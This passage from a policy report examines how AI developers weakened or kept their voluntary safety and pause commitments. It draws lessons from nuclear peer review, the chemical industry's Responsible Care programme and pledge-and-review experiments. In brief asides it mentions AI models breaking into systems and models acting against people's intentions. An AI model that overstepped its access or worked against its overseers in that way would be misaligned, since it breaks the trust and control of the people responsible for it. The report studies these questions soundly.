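The change was also less abrupt than it looks, because the previous version of the policy already contained an exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" for its own models, but it would have had to admit this and press the American government to regulate. In February, Anthropic in effect made the exception part of the main rule.

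Mowshowitz objected that many people had relied on the old promise when making important decisions. He also worried that Anthropic would no longer maintain the practical ability to stop. A company that has promised to pause needs contracts and finances that can survive a delay of several months. Without the promise, managers have much less reason to pay for that flexibility, so the company may be unable to afford a pause even if it later wants one.

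OpenAI had made a similar change ten months earlier. In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, it said it would deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI can adjust its safeguards to account for the risks that other developers' systems already pose. To do so, it must conclude that the adjustment would not increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

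Suppose OpenAI's filter blocks 99% of requests for help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filter blocks only 60%. OpenAI could argue for lowering its own figure to 80%, because a determined attacker would use the rival's model. OpenAI would still be more careful than the rival, but the least careful developer would then determine how careful the others had to be, even if it had never signed a commitment.

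The conditions make this harder to abuse. OpenAI would have to announce the change, and an outside reviewer could ask how it knew that the overall risk had not increased. The change could increase risk if, for example, an attacker found the rival's model unreliable and might have preferred OpenAI's.

Google DeepMind said in its first framework, from 2024, that if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready, the company would either "put on hold further deployment or development" or add other protections. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that the company had since effectively voided its promise to pause, and that Meta had also backslid.

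All four companies had signed the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for what competitors do. They could still claim to comply, because each company chooses its own thresholds and may consider any "relevant risk factors". A company could define its threshold by the risk it adds to what rivals have already created. It would then never have to stop as long as another developer was at least as dangerous. Most readers of the Seoul text surely thought the companies had promised more than that.

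By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Hassabis had said that he would support a pause. The institute noted that each offer depended on many well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The companies had not said what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide, and none had offered to pause first.

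A company may still stop development after weakening its written promise to do so. OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, after it had changed its framework. Anthropic has kept at least one promise even though it lost a contract as a result. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Losing the contract did not stop Anthropic from training its next model, which may be why it kept that promise but weakened its promise to pause.

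### What companies copy from one another

Peer review relies on companies copying their rivals' better practices. Companies could also use their rivals' worse practices to excuse their own, and there are signs of both.

The frameworks themselves are probably the best example of companies copying a competitor's better practice. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed within three months, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. No law or international commitment required a framework then. The companies that published after the Seoul summit had promised governments that they would, so Anthropic's example explains less of their decision to publish.

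Meta may also be copying Anthropic and OpenAI's practice of publishing documents that describe how their models should behave. In a new framework in April 2026, Meta promised to publish such a document and to report how well its models followed it. In June, however, the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had released one.

Clauses about competitors spread too. Anthropic had a narrow one in 2024, OpenAI added its own in April 2025, and Anthropic adopted a much broader one in February 2026. One reviewer for the institute blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". The dates support only part of this claim. OpenAI had already changed its framework by then, but Anthropic could have influenced Google's and Meta's latest versions, which date from April 2026.

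Military work followed a similar pattern. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, and all four reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. Each may have felt freer to do so once another had. But all four were also responding to the American government's demand for defence AI, and might have changed their policies regardless of what the others did.

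In most of these cases, the only evidence that one company imitated another is that it acted later. Two companies can make similar changes because they face the same law or sell to the same buyer, or because researchers move between them. A company could settle the question by recording whether a competitor's practice influenced each policy change.

The wording of the policies is better evidence of what the companies intend. The companies state that they may do less if a rival does less. Anthropic also promises to match competitors with strong safeguards, at least while those competitors have them. To keep that promise, it needs to know what the competitors' safeguards are and whether they work. A joint review could provide that information.

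### The effect of legal deadlines

Several companies expanded their frameworks just as laws in California and the European Union began to apply to them. Anthropic makes it unusually easy to separate the influence of voluntary commitments from that of the law, because it describes its voluntary policy in one document and its legal duties in another, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers received a detailed comparison of the two.

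The compliance document covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which the voluntary policy leaves out. Both are among the four risks that developers must always consider under the EU's code of practice. The compliance document also describes large-scale harm as more than 50 deaths in a single incident or a billion dollars of damage, which is very close to the definition in California's SB 53. The law therefore seems to have led even Anthropic, which has the highest grade in the index, to write down things that its voluntary policy left out.

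Google DeepMind's recent additions, on manipulation and on models that act against people's intentions, also match the EU's list. This makes the law at least as good an explanation for the additions as pressure from rivals or graders. It doesn't prove the law caused them, because researchers had worried about both risks for years.

Before SB 53 took effect, other companies had used quite different definitions of severe harm. In April 2025 OpenAI defined it as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In August 2025 xAI used more than 100 deaths or a billion dollars. A legal definition gives readers a common measure, which they did not have during two years of voluntary frameworks.

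Laws can also discourage developers from making promises. SB 53 lets California penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework, and Anthropic moved many of its goals into a separate roadmap less than two months after the law took effect. Mowshowitz wondered whether it did so to avoid violating SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. He had no direct evidence, and Anthropic had another reason to move the goals, since it expected to update them often. But if he was right, the law made the framework more reliable by encouraging Anthropic to promise less in it.

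Not every company responded to the deadlines. Mistral, which is based in France, still had no framework on 3 June 2026, two months before the European Commission could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models.

### Whether outside scrutiny changed anything

The Stanford transparency index shows the clearest effect of scrutiny. For the May 2024 edition, the researchers asked developers to report on their own practices instead of only searching for public documents. The companies responded with a lot of previously unpublished information, which explains much of the rise from 37 to 58. They may have changed nothing except what they disclosed. The later fall suggests that the effect of a single round of scrutiny does not last.

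Other cases are harder to interpret. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's ranking after it published its fuller framework. Its poor grade the previous winter may have prompted the change, but so may its new AI leadership or new legal duties. xAI answered the institute's previous survey but not the 2026 one, and its grade fell. A company that expects a bad grade may decide not to cooperate, and a voluntary scheme would have to persuade such companies to stay.

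METR's review of Anthropic's risk report led to at most two small corrections. METR had evidence from one company and asked precise questions, whereas the indexes give each company dozens of grades and leave it to decide which ones matter. A developer can correct a misreported survey answer in an afternoon, but improving a D for "existential safety" would take longer.

Published scores may influence companies more by helping other people put pressure on them than by prompting the companies to act on their own. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an index that has ranked technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015. The study, which drew on interviews with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others, found that campaigners could use the results because they were easy to understand and made news. Employees, customers and legislators could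 use a review of AI developers in the same way, but only if they can see which promise a company broke.

### What the scores cannot show

None of these studies has a proper comparison group. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the White House commitments, and only after they signed. To measure the effect of signing, a researcher would also need scores for companies that did not sign and scores from before the signing. If OpenAI had already met 20 of the 30 indicators in June 2023, for example, its score of 25 would be much weaker evidence that signing changed its behavior.

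The Summer 2026 index allows a very rough comparison between companies that signed the Seoul commitments and companies that did not. Z.ai (0.88) and Mistral (0.33) signed but published no framework. Alibaba Cloud (0.87) and DeepSeek (0.47) were not among the 16 Seoul companies and have no framework either. The two pairs had similar scores, so there is no sign here that signing alone makes a company safer, but four companies in two countries with very different laws can't settle the matter.

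The Future of Life Institute, which grades the companies, also campaigns on the risks of AI. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe, but a company that disagrees with the call has not broken any promise. Another indicator rewards companies for answering the institute's survey. The institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but one of them runs a group that lobbies for AI regulation, and another helped start a well-known public statement about the dangers of AI.

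Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit its open-weight approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is fair for some of the indicators, because a company that gives away its weights can't be judged on how well it keeps them secret. But Mistral could still publish a safety framework, as it had promised to do in Seoul.

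Two of the four researchers behind the White House study also work on the Stanford transparency index, so they already had reasons to value disclosure. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, had a role in the EU's codes of practice, which the paper discloses and describes as unrelated. The researchers partly made up for this by publishing the evidence and reasoning for all 480 scores, so anyone who thinks they treated Apple unfairly can check and dispute each of its 30 scores. The Summer 2026 index includes the evidence given to its reviewers but not how each reviewer graded it.

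## What peer review achieved in nuclear power and chemicals

Voluntary safety schemes in nuclear power and chemicals provide decades of evidence, whereas AI developers' commitments date only from 2023. In 1979 American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, which now run far more reliably than they did then. Ten years later, chemical companies started a programme in which each member assessed itself. Two studies found no sign that members reduced pollution faster than other companies, and members may have done worse.

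### How nuclear operators examine one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, and before the end of the year the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The operators believed that another accident at any plant could ruin them all. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) takes its title from that belief and describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

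Every company licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO, which has 22 members. In May 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* for other countries to review. INPO wrote the part explaining its own methods, so that part is a better guide to the procedures than to how well they work.

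INPO first writes standards, with the industry's help, for 15 areas of a plant's work. These standards are often stricter than federal rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks whether a plant complies with the law, while INPO assesses how close it comes to the industry's best practice.

An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. Full reviews, usually by 18 to 25 specialists, alternate with smaller visits by as few as four people, though INPO sends more if the plant has been performing badly. The reviewers examine maintenance, training, fire protection and other areas. They also watch operators respond to simulated emergencies, and learn more from this than they would from reading the emergency manual.

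Many of the reviewers work for other operators. INPO has about 305 permanent employees and borrows others from its members for 18 to 24 months at a time. It also expected the industry to lend about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. Reviewers from other plants can spot problems that a plant's own staff have stopped noticing, and they bring good ideas back to their own plants. Members' fees pay for most of INPO's budget of about $110 million a year.

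At the end of the visit, the team explains its findings to the operator's chief executive and gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5. INPO also ranks the plants from best to worst for the chief executives in a closed session at an annual conference, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Claims Journal reported in 2010 that chief executives had to attend a meeting on the evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants answered to their peers for the problems and explained how they would fix them.

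INPO then checks whether the plant has made the corrections. Between visits, it collects operating data and sends each plant's leaders an assessment twice a quarter. Operators must share the most urgent reports of equipment failures and other events within six working days. If INPO sees a serious pattern, it issues recommendations that every member must act on, and it checks on later visits whether they did.

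INPO's work on electrical generators is an example of how peer review can operate over many years. Main generator failures doubled between 1999 and 2003, and emergency shutdowns caused by generator problems rose from about two a year to about five. INPO began special visits in 2004, suspended them after performance improved, and started monitoring generators again in 2016 when new problems appeared.

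If a member ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can raise it with the member's chief executive and then with its board, and INPO can eventually suspend the company. A poor evaluation can also raise a member's insurance premiums if it belongs to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, because those members have told INPO to send the insurer their evaluation reports.

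The public does not see the reports. Members must not pass them to outsiders or use them to gain a competitive advantage, because INPO believes that plant staff would otherwise be less candid. INPO's example therefore shows that peer review can operate without public disclosure, but not that the two can work together.

The NRC is an important exception to this secrecy. If INPO finds that a plant has broken federal rules, it tells the operator to report the problem and makes sure the NRC hears about it if the operator does not. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant by 2000, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

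### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing

Claims Journal reported that American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by 2010. INPO, using a slightly different measure, put the median above 93% at the end of 2024. Workers' radiation exposure and the rate of industrial accidents were close to record lows.

This is strong evidence that the plants improved, but weaker evidence that peer review was the reason. Every operator joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with similar companies that stayed out. The government also responded to the accident with more regulations and greater enforcement, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* pointed out. The operators had decades to learn from experience, too, and a strong financial reason to do so. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), INPO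 executive Jeff Place says that restarting a plant after even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

Camacho also described a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect on US reactors. It found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This finding supports giving INPO some of the credit, although any such model depends on assumptions about what operators would have done without INPO.

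Reliable output is also an imperfect measure of safety. A plant that avoids emergency shutdowns may well be safer, but managers can also keep a plant running by putting off an inspection. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking cooling water had corroded nearly six inches of the metal on top of the reactor vessel, leaving about a quarter of an inch. Lochbaum (2017) wrote that a breach could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island. Managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection to save money and restart the reactor quickly.

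The plant's operator had belonged to INPO throughout, so more than 20 years of peer review had not prevented the near miss. In 2003, after several cases of corrosion from similar leaks, INPO began special visits to look for such corrosion. Peer review does seem to have helped other plants learn from the near miss.

### Start-ups that have not joined

INPO now has to persuade companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident to join. In April 2026, Camacho reported that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join as early as that year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join INPO programmes, and the other four did not say whether they would.

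An adviser to Aalo said it was too early to commit fully before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. The concern is reasonable because INPO developed its methods for large conventional plants. Many of the start-ups also have only designs and will not generate electricity for years. INPO already had 11 suppliers in the programme and had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies, so newcomers as a group are not rejecting it.

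But the start-ups have less reason to join than the older operators did. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers have not seen how INPO improves reliability and are more likely to regard it as red tape. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect power plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified many of its planned changes by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and has called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If the NRC relies more on INPO while new companies stay outside it, some reactors could get less scrutiny from both.

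### A chemical programme without inspectors

The chemical industry also acted after a disaster, the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

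The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but left companies to set their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. King and Lenox noted that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association did not require an outside check. It began offering help to companies making slow progress, but by 2000 it had not expelled any company for failing to follow the codes. One board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

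According to Nash, trade associations have tended to impose environmental codes where the public or the government thinks an industry is unsafe or cannot control itself. This gives members a reason to look responsible as well as to be responsible. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identified three resulting problems: bad performers may join to hide among better ones, members may sign the code without doing the work, and companies outside the programme may benefit from the better reputation that others worked for.

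### What happened to members' pollution

King and Lenox tested Responsible Care with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. The programme included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and its members owned roughly a third of the facilities. Non-members therefore provided the comparison that is missing for INPO.

The researchers used emissions of 246 toxic chemicals that facilities had to report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its danger, based on the size of spill that would trigger an emergency response. The threshold was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each facility's weighted total with the total expected for its size and branch of the industry.

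King and Lenox found that companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly, relative to the rest of their industry, than non-members did. The effect of membership was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. But that test relied on the few companies that joined late or left early, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The safest conclusion is that they found no sign of a benefit.

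Pollution from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. It fell faster after Responsible Care began, but this was because non-members began improving faster, while members improved at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have drawn campaigners' attention to non-members.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. It tried to separate the effect of membership from companies' reasons for joining. For example, if companies joined because their plants were hard to clean up, a simple comparison of members with non-members would make the programme look worse than it was.

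They dealt with this partly by using facts about a company's other plants. For example, if Dow Chemical faced local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care would be cheaper for Dow because it would have to do some of the work anyway. That pressure would not directly change pollution at Dow's plant in Louisiana, so the researchers could use it to help estimate how membership affected pollution there. They also used companies' membership of the trade association before the programme existed.

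They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with a similar plant whose owner was not a member. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline. Pollution relative to the plant's size also rose, by 15.1%.

The estimate depends on the Louisiana plant not learning from the work in New Jersey. If Dow used the same new equipment in both places, the method would not separate the effect of the equipment from that of the programme. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study with fewer plants, found no average reduction in air pollution relative to plant size, and several of its calculations showed increases of only 7–9%. Both versions give reason to doubt that Responsible Care reduced pollution, but the size of the increase is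 less certain.

Neither pollution study shows whether members had fewer accidents, which would be a closer comparison with nuclear safety. A company could barely reduce its routine emissions and still get better at preventing explosions. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran treated accidents as a separate question and put the industry's losses from them at $3 billion to $5 billion a year.

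### After outsiders began to check

Responsible Care changed in the early 2000s. When Lenox presented the research in 2002, a representative of the programme replied that the industry had replaced the old codes with a modern management system. The industry had also introduced a compulsory security programme that third parties verified, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Nick Basta later wrote in a trade magazine that compliance and auditing were mandatory, and he thought the programme put the chemical industry ahead of other manufacturers.

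The pollution data in both studies ended by 2001, so they can't show whether certification worked. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limited their warning to programmes without certification. King was more positive, writing in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise". That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure members' pollution.

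Researchers also disagree about whether voluntary pollution programmes work. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cited some studies that found them quite effective and others that found them useless or harmful. Responsible Care's early record is therefore a warning about one design, in which companies graded themselves and faced almost no consequences.

### Why the results may have differed

| Feature | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 |
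|---|---|---|
| Shared cost of an accident | One accident could stop the whole industry from growing | Bhopal damaged the reputation of every company |
| Inspection on site | About every two years, by teams that include other operators' staff | None required |
| Consequences of poor performance | Criticism from other chief executives, an effect on insurance rates, possible suspension | Offers of help, and no expulsions by 2000 |
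| Regulator behind the programme | The NRC, which can shut a plant | None that enforced the codes |
| Members | 22, all nuclear operators | About 180, in many branches of the industry |

Both industries had seen one company's disaster hurt the others, so shared harm can't explain the difference by itself. King and Lenox suggested that the type of harm mattered. The chemical companies were mainly protecting their reputation, which a trade association can improve without reducing the industry's pollution. Nuclear operators had to prevent meltdowns, which publicity can't do.

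King later listed three things that successful programmes tend to have: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on members, and a way to discuss and change the rules. Responsible Care held thousands of meetings and other forums a year, but it lacked impartial checks and a credible threat. This suggests that these two matter more than discussion alone. But two programmes aren't enough to show which feature made the most difference, and the evidence is about reliability in nuclear power and pollution in chemicals.

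### The same features among AI developers

An accident at one AI developer does some harm to the others, as Australia's planned rules for the whole industry show. But it can also help them, because a customer who stops trusting ChatGPT can switch to Claude the same day. Since people can tell AI products apart, as they could not with chemical companies, a careful developer may hope to escape a rival's bad reputation.

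It can also be hard to make the right company pay for harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which draws on liability rules in nuclear power and aviation, argues that developers' lack of transparency makes it hard to establish who is responsible. If the company at fault can avoid paying, the main consequence that developers share is stricter regulation, and a company that expects such regulation anyway has little more to lose.

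Outsiders have begun to inspect AI developers on site. METR's six staff at Anthropic have access similar to that of INPO's reviewers, but they come from an evaluator rather than a rival developer. Borrowing staff from within the industry, as INPO does, would be much harder, because an engineer on loan for 18 months would probably learn a lot about how a competitor trains its models.

INPO's event reports would be easier to copy than its visits. For example, when Anthropic searched its old records for break-ins by its own models, a host like INPO could have told every other developer to do the same and later checked that they had. Such reports would also suit the speed of AI development better than a visit every two years.

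A poor review has much milder consequences for AI developers than for nuclear operators. The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades, so AI developers face more public embarrassment than nuclear operators do, but their chief executives do not have to answer to their peers at a meeting. Developers could start holding such meetings quickly if they limited them to safety practices. Reviews would take longer to affect insurance prices, because insurers would need to trust the reviews and developers would need to carry enough insurance for the price to matter.

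The NRC has much more power over a reactor than most authorities have over a frontier model. California's fines under SB 53 are small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, though European enforcement and Australia's planned penalties add to the threat. The planned AI standards authority could copy one of INPO's rules now by telling the relevant government about any serious incident that a member hid despite being legally required to report it.

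The small number of frontier developers should make cooperation easier. Even if all nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index joined, the programme would have fewer than half as many members as INPO. But these companies differ from one another more than INPO's 22 operators of large reactors do, since some release their model weights and some are in China. INPO is having a similar difficulty with small reactors. A programme would need some standards for all developers, such as reporting incidents, and others specific to each type.

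### Whether cooperation can survive competition

Nuclear operators hardly compete. King and Lenox noted, following Rees, that government regulation had reduced economic competition in the industry. An operator that shows another how to avoid a shutdown seldom loses customers by doing so. AI developers, by contrast, compete worldwide for customers and researchers, and a delay of a few months can matter a great deal. RAND wrote in a study of security at frontier AI companies that competitive pressures raise questions about whether self-regulation is adequate.

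This is a serious objection, but INPO's later history weakens it a little. Since deregulation, some American operators compete, and they still share safety information through INPO while keeping electricity market information private. AI developers could similarly share safety methods and keep capability plans private.

Aviation is probably a better comparison on this point. Simpson and colleagues credited industry groups with improving safety in both aviation and nuclear power, based on incident statistics, case histories and expert assessments. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute pointed out that aviation is much more exposed to market forces than nuclear power. Companies can evidently cooperate on safety even when they compete hard.

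However, airlines can often share a safety lesson without giving away much of what they sell. If one airline finds that ice can block a sensor, a rival can fix its own aircraft without learning the first airline's fares or future routes. In AI, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better product, so sharing it may help a competitor win customers. Aviation's example is therefore stronger evidence for cooperating on incidents, testing and security than for showing rivals a whole safety plan, and it is weaker still as evidence for showing them capability plans.

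## What reviews between states and experiments show about peer pressure

Nuclear operators and airlines answer to regulators as well as to one another, so the effect of peer criticism can't be isolated from their safety records. It can be isolated in a laboratory experiment, because the researchers decide which groups get a review. Governments also review one another's policies under treaties that carry no penalties. These reviews are more realistic than an experiment, but their effects are much harder to determine.

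### A game with pledges and grades

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested the Paris Agreement's approach, under which each country sets its own climate target and others examine it. They had 195 students in Germany play a game in groups of five, without telling them it was about climate change.

Each player received 5 black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute to the group. Every contributed chip paid 5 cents to each of the five players. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, everyone lost €20. Each chip above 50 cut the risk of that loss by two percentage points, so the risk reached zero at 100. A group had only 25 black chips, so some players had to contribute red ones to reduce the risk at all.

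Each player also had a fund of €19, so nobody could end up owing money. Each player left with €24 if everyone contributed everything, and with €14.50 if nobody contributed. A player who kept all 20 chips while the other four gave all of theirs would have €38.50 and a 40% chance of losing €20 of it, for an average of €30.50.

Each player first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal was adopted. The players then pledged individual amounts and contributed in two stages. After the first stage, they saw what the others had given. The target and the pledges were not binding. In three of the four versions, the players also graded one another from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient") and saw everyone's average grade. The grades did not affect earnings.

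Barrett (2015), in *Design of a Climate Agreement*, presented the average results in chips per group:

| When players graded one another | Groups | Target | Pledged | Contributed | Range of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 84.0 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 35–78 |
| After the pledges | 10 | 95.2 | 90.0 | 64.2 | 54–85 |
| Between the two contributions | 9 | 88.2 | 83.6 | 63.6 | 30–92 |
| After both contributions | 10 | 96.7 | 91.5 | 69.0 | 25–95 |

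In all three versions with grades, pledges rose by more chips than contributions did. Groups whose players gave grades at the end, for example, pledged 16.8 more chips than groups without grades but contributed only 10.9 more. The average gap between pledges and contributions was 16.6 chips without review and between 20 and 26 with it.

None of the increases in contributions was statistically significant by the main test. The largest, 19%, came close to significance and would have cut the average risk of the €20 loss from 84% to 62%, a worthwhile reduction if it were real. With about ten groups in each version and huge differences between groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It gives good evidence that review raises promises, but leaves open whether review also raises contributions a little.

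Review seems to have worked indirectly. Players who expected grades proposed higher targets, groups with higher targets made higher pledges, and players who pledged more tended to contribute more, but the effect weakened at each step.

The players did notice broken promises. Before anyone had contributed, each extra chip a player pledged improved that player's grade by about a third of a point. At the end, among players who had contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more got worse grades. Players also judged themselves generously. In the final review, they gave themselves an average grade of 2.4, while the others gave them 3.6 (lower is better).

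### Why a player might promise more and give the same

Suppose Mia's group will contribute more than 50 chips, and she plans to give 12, including all her black ones. Each extra red chip would cost her €1 and return 45 cents, with 5 cents from the direct payment and 40 cents from the value to her of a lower risk. She would lose 55 cents on each one.

Now suppose that a pledge of 18 chips from Mia would encourage the others to give two more chips in total. If Mia broke the pledge, she would get a bad grade, which she would dislike as much as losing 50 cents.

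| Mia's choice | Gain from the others' chips | Cost of six more chips | Cost of a bad grade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge 12, give 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pledge 18, give 12 | €0.90 | 0 | −€0.50 | €0.40 |
| Pledge 18, give 18 | €0.90 | −€3.30 | 0 | −€2.40 |

Mia does best by promising 18 and giving 12. She would keep the larger promise only if a bad grade bothered her as much as losing €3.30. A developer might face the same choice in January. Announcing an ambitious safety goal could reassure its rivals and customers, but doing the work could be worse for the developer than the criticism it would get in December for not doing it.

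### Later experiments

In a later experiment, the participants mostly kept their promises but didn't promise much. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) had 371 people in Singapore play a game in groups of three for up to 18 rounds. Each participant chose how much to produce. Producing more earned more money but raised everyone's risk of losing that round's income. In theory, purely selfish players would each have produced 25.8 units, while 19.2 would have been best for the group.

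After three rounds, some groups could pledge limits on their production, and in some of those groups, participants who exceeded their pledges paid a penalty. Some groups also awarded reputation points after every round, and the winner had a tree planted in their name. Average production stayed between 23.2 and 24.0 in every version, including the one with no pledges, penalties or points.

Among those who joined an agreement without penalties, at least 90% of production choices complied with the pledge. But only 33% of pledges were below what the participant had produced in the first three rounds, and the share fell to 16% with reputation points. That drop was not significant once Del Ponte and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, so it is only weak evidence that review makes people more cautious. Participants gave fewer points to those who produced more, but they did not reward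 ambitious pledges. Losing points did not lead participants to produce less.

A review of AI developers could fail in either of the ways seen in the two experiments. Developers could promise a lot and fall short, as Barrett and Dannenberg's players did, or keep promises that are too easy, as the players in Singapore did.

Review worked better when it gave each player a veto. In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (Lippert and Tremewan, 2021), two players each had 12 units and chose how many to pledge to a shared fund. The pledges took effect automatically if both players accepted them. In the simplest version, if either refused, both kept their original 12. If one player pledged 12 and the other 6, for example, accepting would leave the first with 13.5 units and the second with 19.5. If the first player refused, they would lose 1.5 units and the second would lose 7.5, compared with accepting.

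Players earned more in total with the veto than without it, and in the simplest version of the game the improvement lasted for all 20 rounds. Generous players could make a large pledge without fear that the other player would exploit it. But the game didn't let players accept a deal and then break it, as an AI developer could with a voluntary plan. An agreement that let rivals veto one another's capability plans would also be the kind that competition law is most likely to forbid.

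Some supporters of a voluntary scheme want companies to start with easy commitments and add harder ones later. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) found in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?* that starting with easier cooperation did not build trust and reduced cooperation when the task became harder. Pledge and review did not significantly increase cooperation by itself, but it offset the harm from the easy start. A developer that began by disclosing its training courses might therefore be no readier to disclose its security schedule two years later. The organisers would do better to agree on the harder disclosures, with dates, at the beginning.

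### How countries review one another's nuclear safety

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments report about every three years on how they keep their nuclear plants safe. Other governments read the reports, send written questions, and discuss the answers in groups at a meeting in Vienna. These reviews cover national rules and regulators, whereas INPO, the American nuclear operators' institute, inspects individual plants.

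Because the pandemic disrupted the schedule, governments held the eighth and ninth review meetings together in 2023. The group that examined the United States praised one practice that few others had adopted, a safety basis for renewing reactor licences for up to 80 years. It also identified four areas of good performance and six challenges. The American regulator, the NRC, listed these and said where its next report dealt with each.

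Four of the six challenges on the NRC's list began with the word "continuing" and a fifth with "sustaining", so the list mostly meant carrying on with what the United States was already doing. The sixth was more pointed, because the group wanted the United States to decide when to host another visit from international experts and what it would cover. Their last visit, apart from a follow-up in 2014, was in 2010 and covered only the American regulator's oversight of operating reactors.

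The NRC wrote in its next report, finished in August 2025, that it was still "evaluating" a future visit. The United States had responded to the question but, after more than two years, still had not decided. The convention was still useful because the NRC had to disclose this in a public document that other governments would examine in April 2026, though those governments could do little except ask again. AI developers seldom have to account for the previous year's recommendations in this way.

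The governments have also found it hard to raise their shared standard. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, they considered amending the convention's article on the design and construction of plants. In 2015 they decided against the amendment and unanimously adopted a declaration that recommitted them to the existing principles without creating new requirements.

### Peer reviews at the OECD

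The OECD uses peer reviews in most of the areas it works on, according to Conzelmann's *Peer reviews*. In a typical review, officials from one or two other member countries work with OECD staff to study the reviewed government's answers to a questionnaire, visit the country and question its officials. A committee of all the members then discusses a draft report and its recommendations, and the government later reports on what it has done. The OECD examines AI companies much less closely, publishing their Hiroshima answers without checking them.

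The OECD's Working Group on Bribery examines whether governments enforce a 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials. Examiners check both a country's laws and whether its authorities investigate and prosecute companies, so a country with an excellent law can still get a poor review. Reviews of AI developers should likewise mark down a company whose staff ignore its well-written framework.

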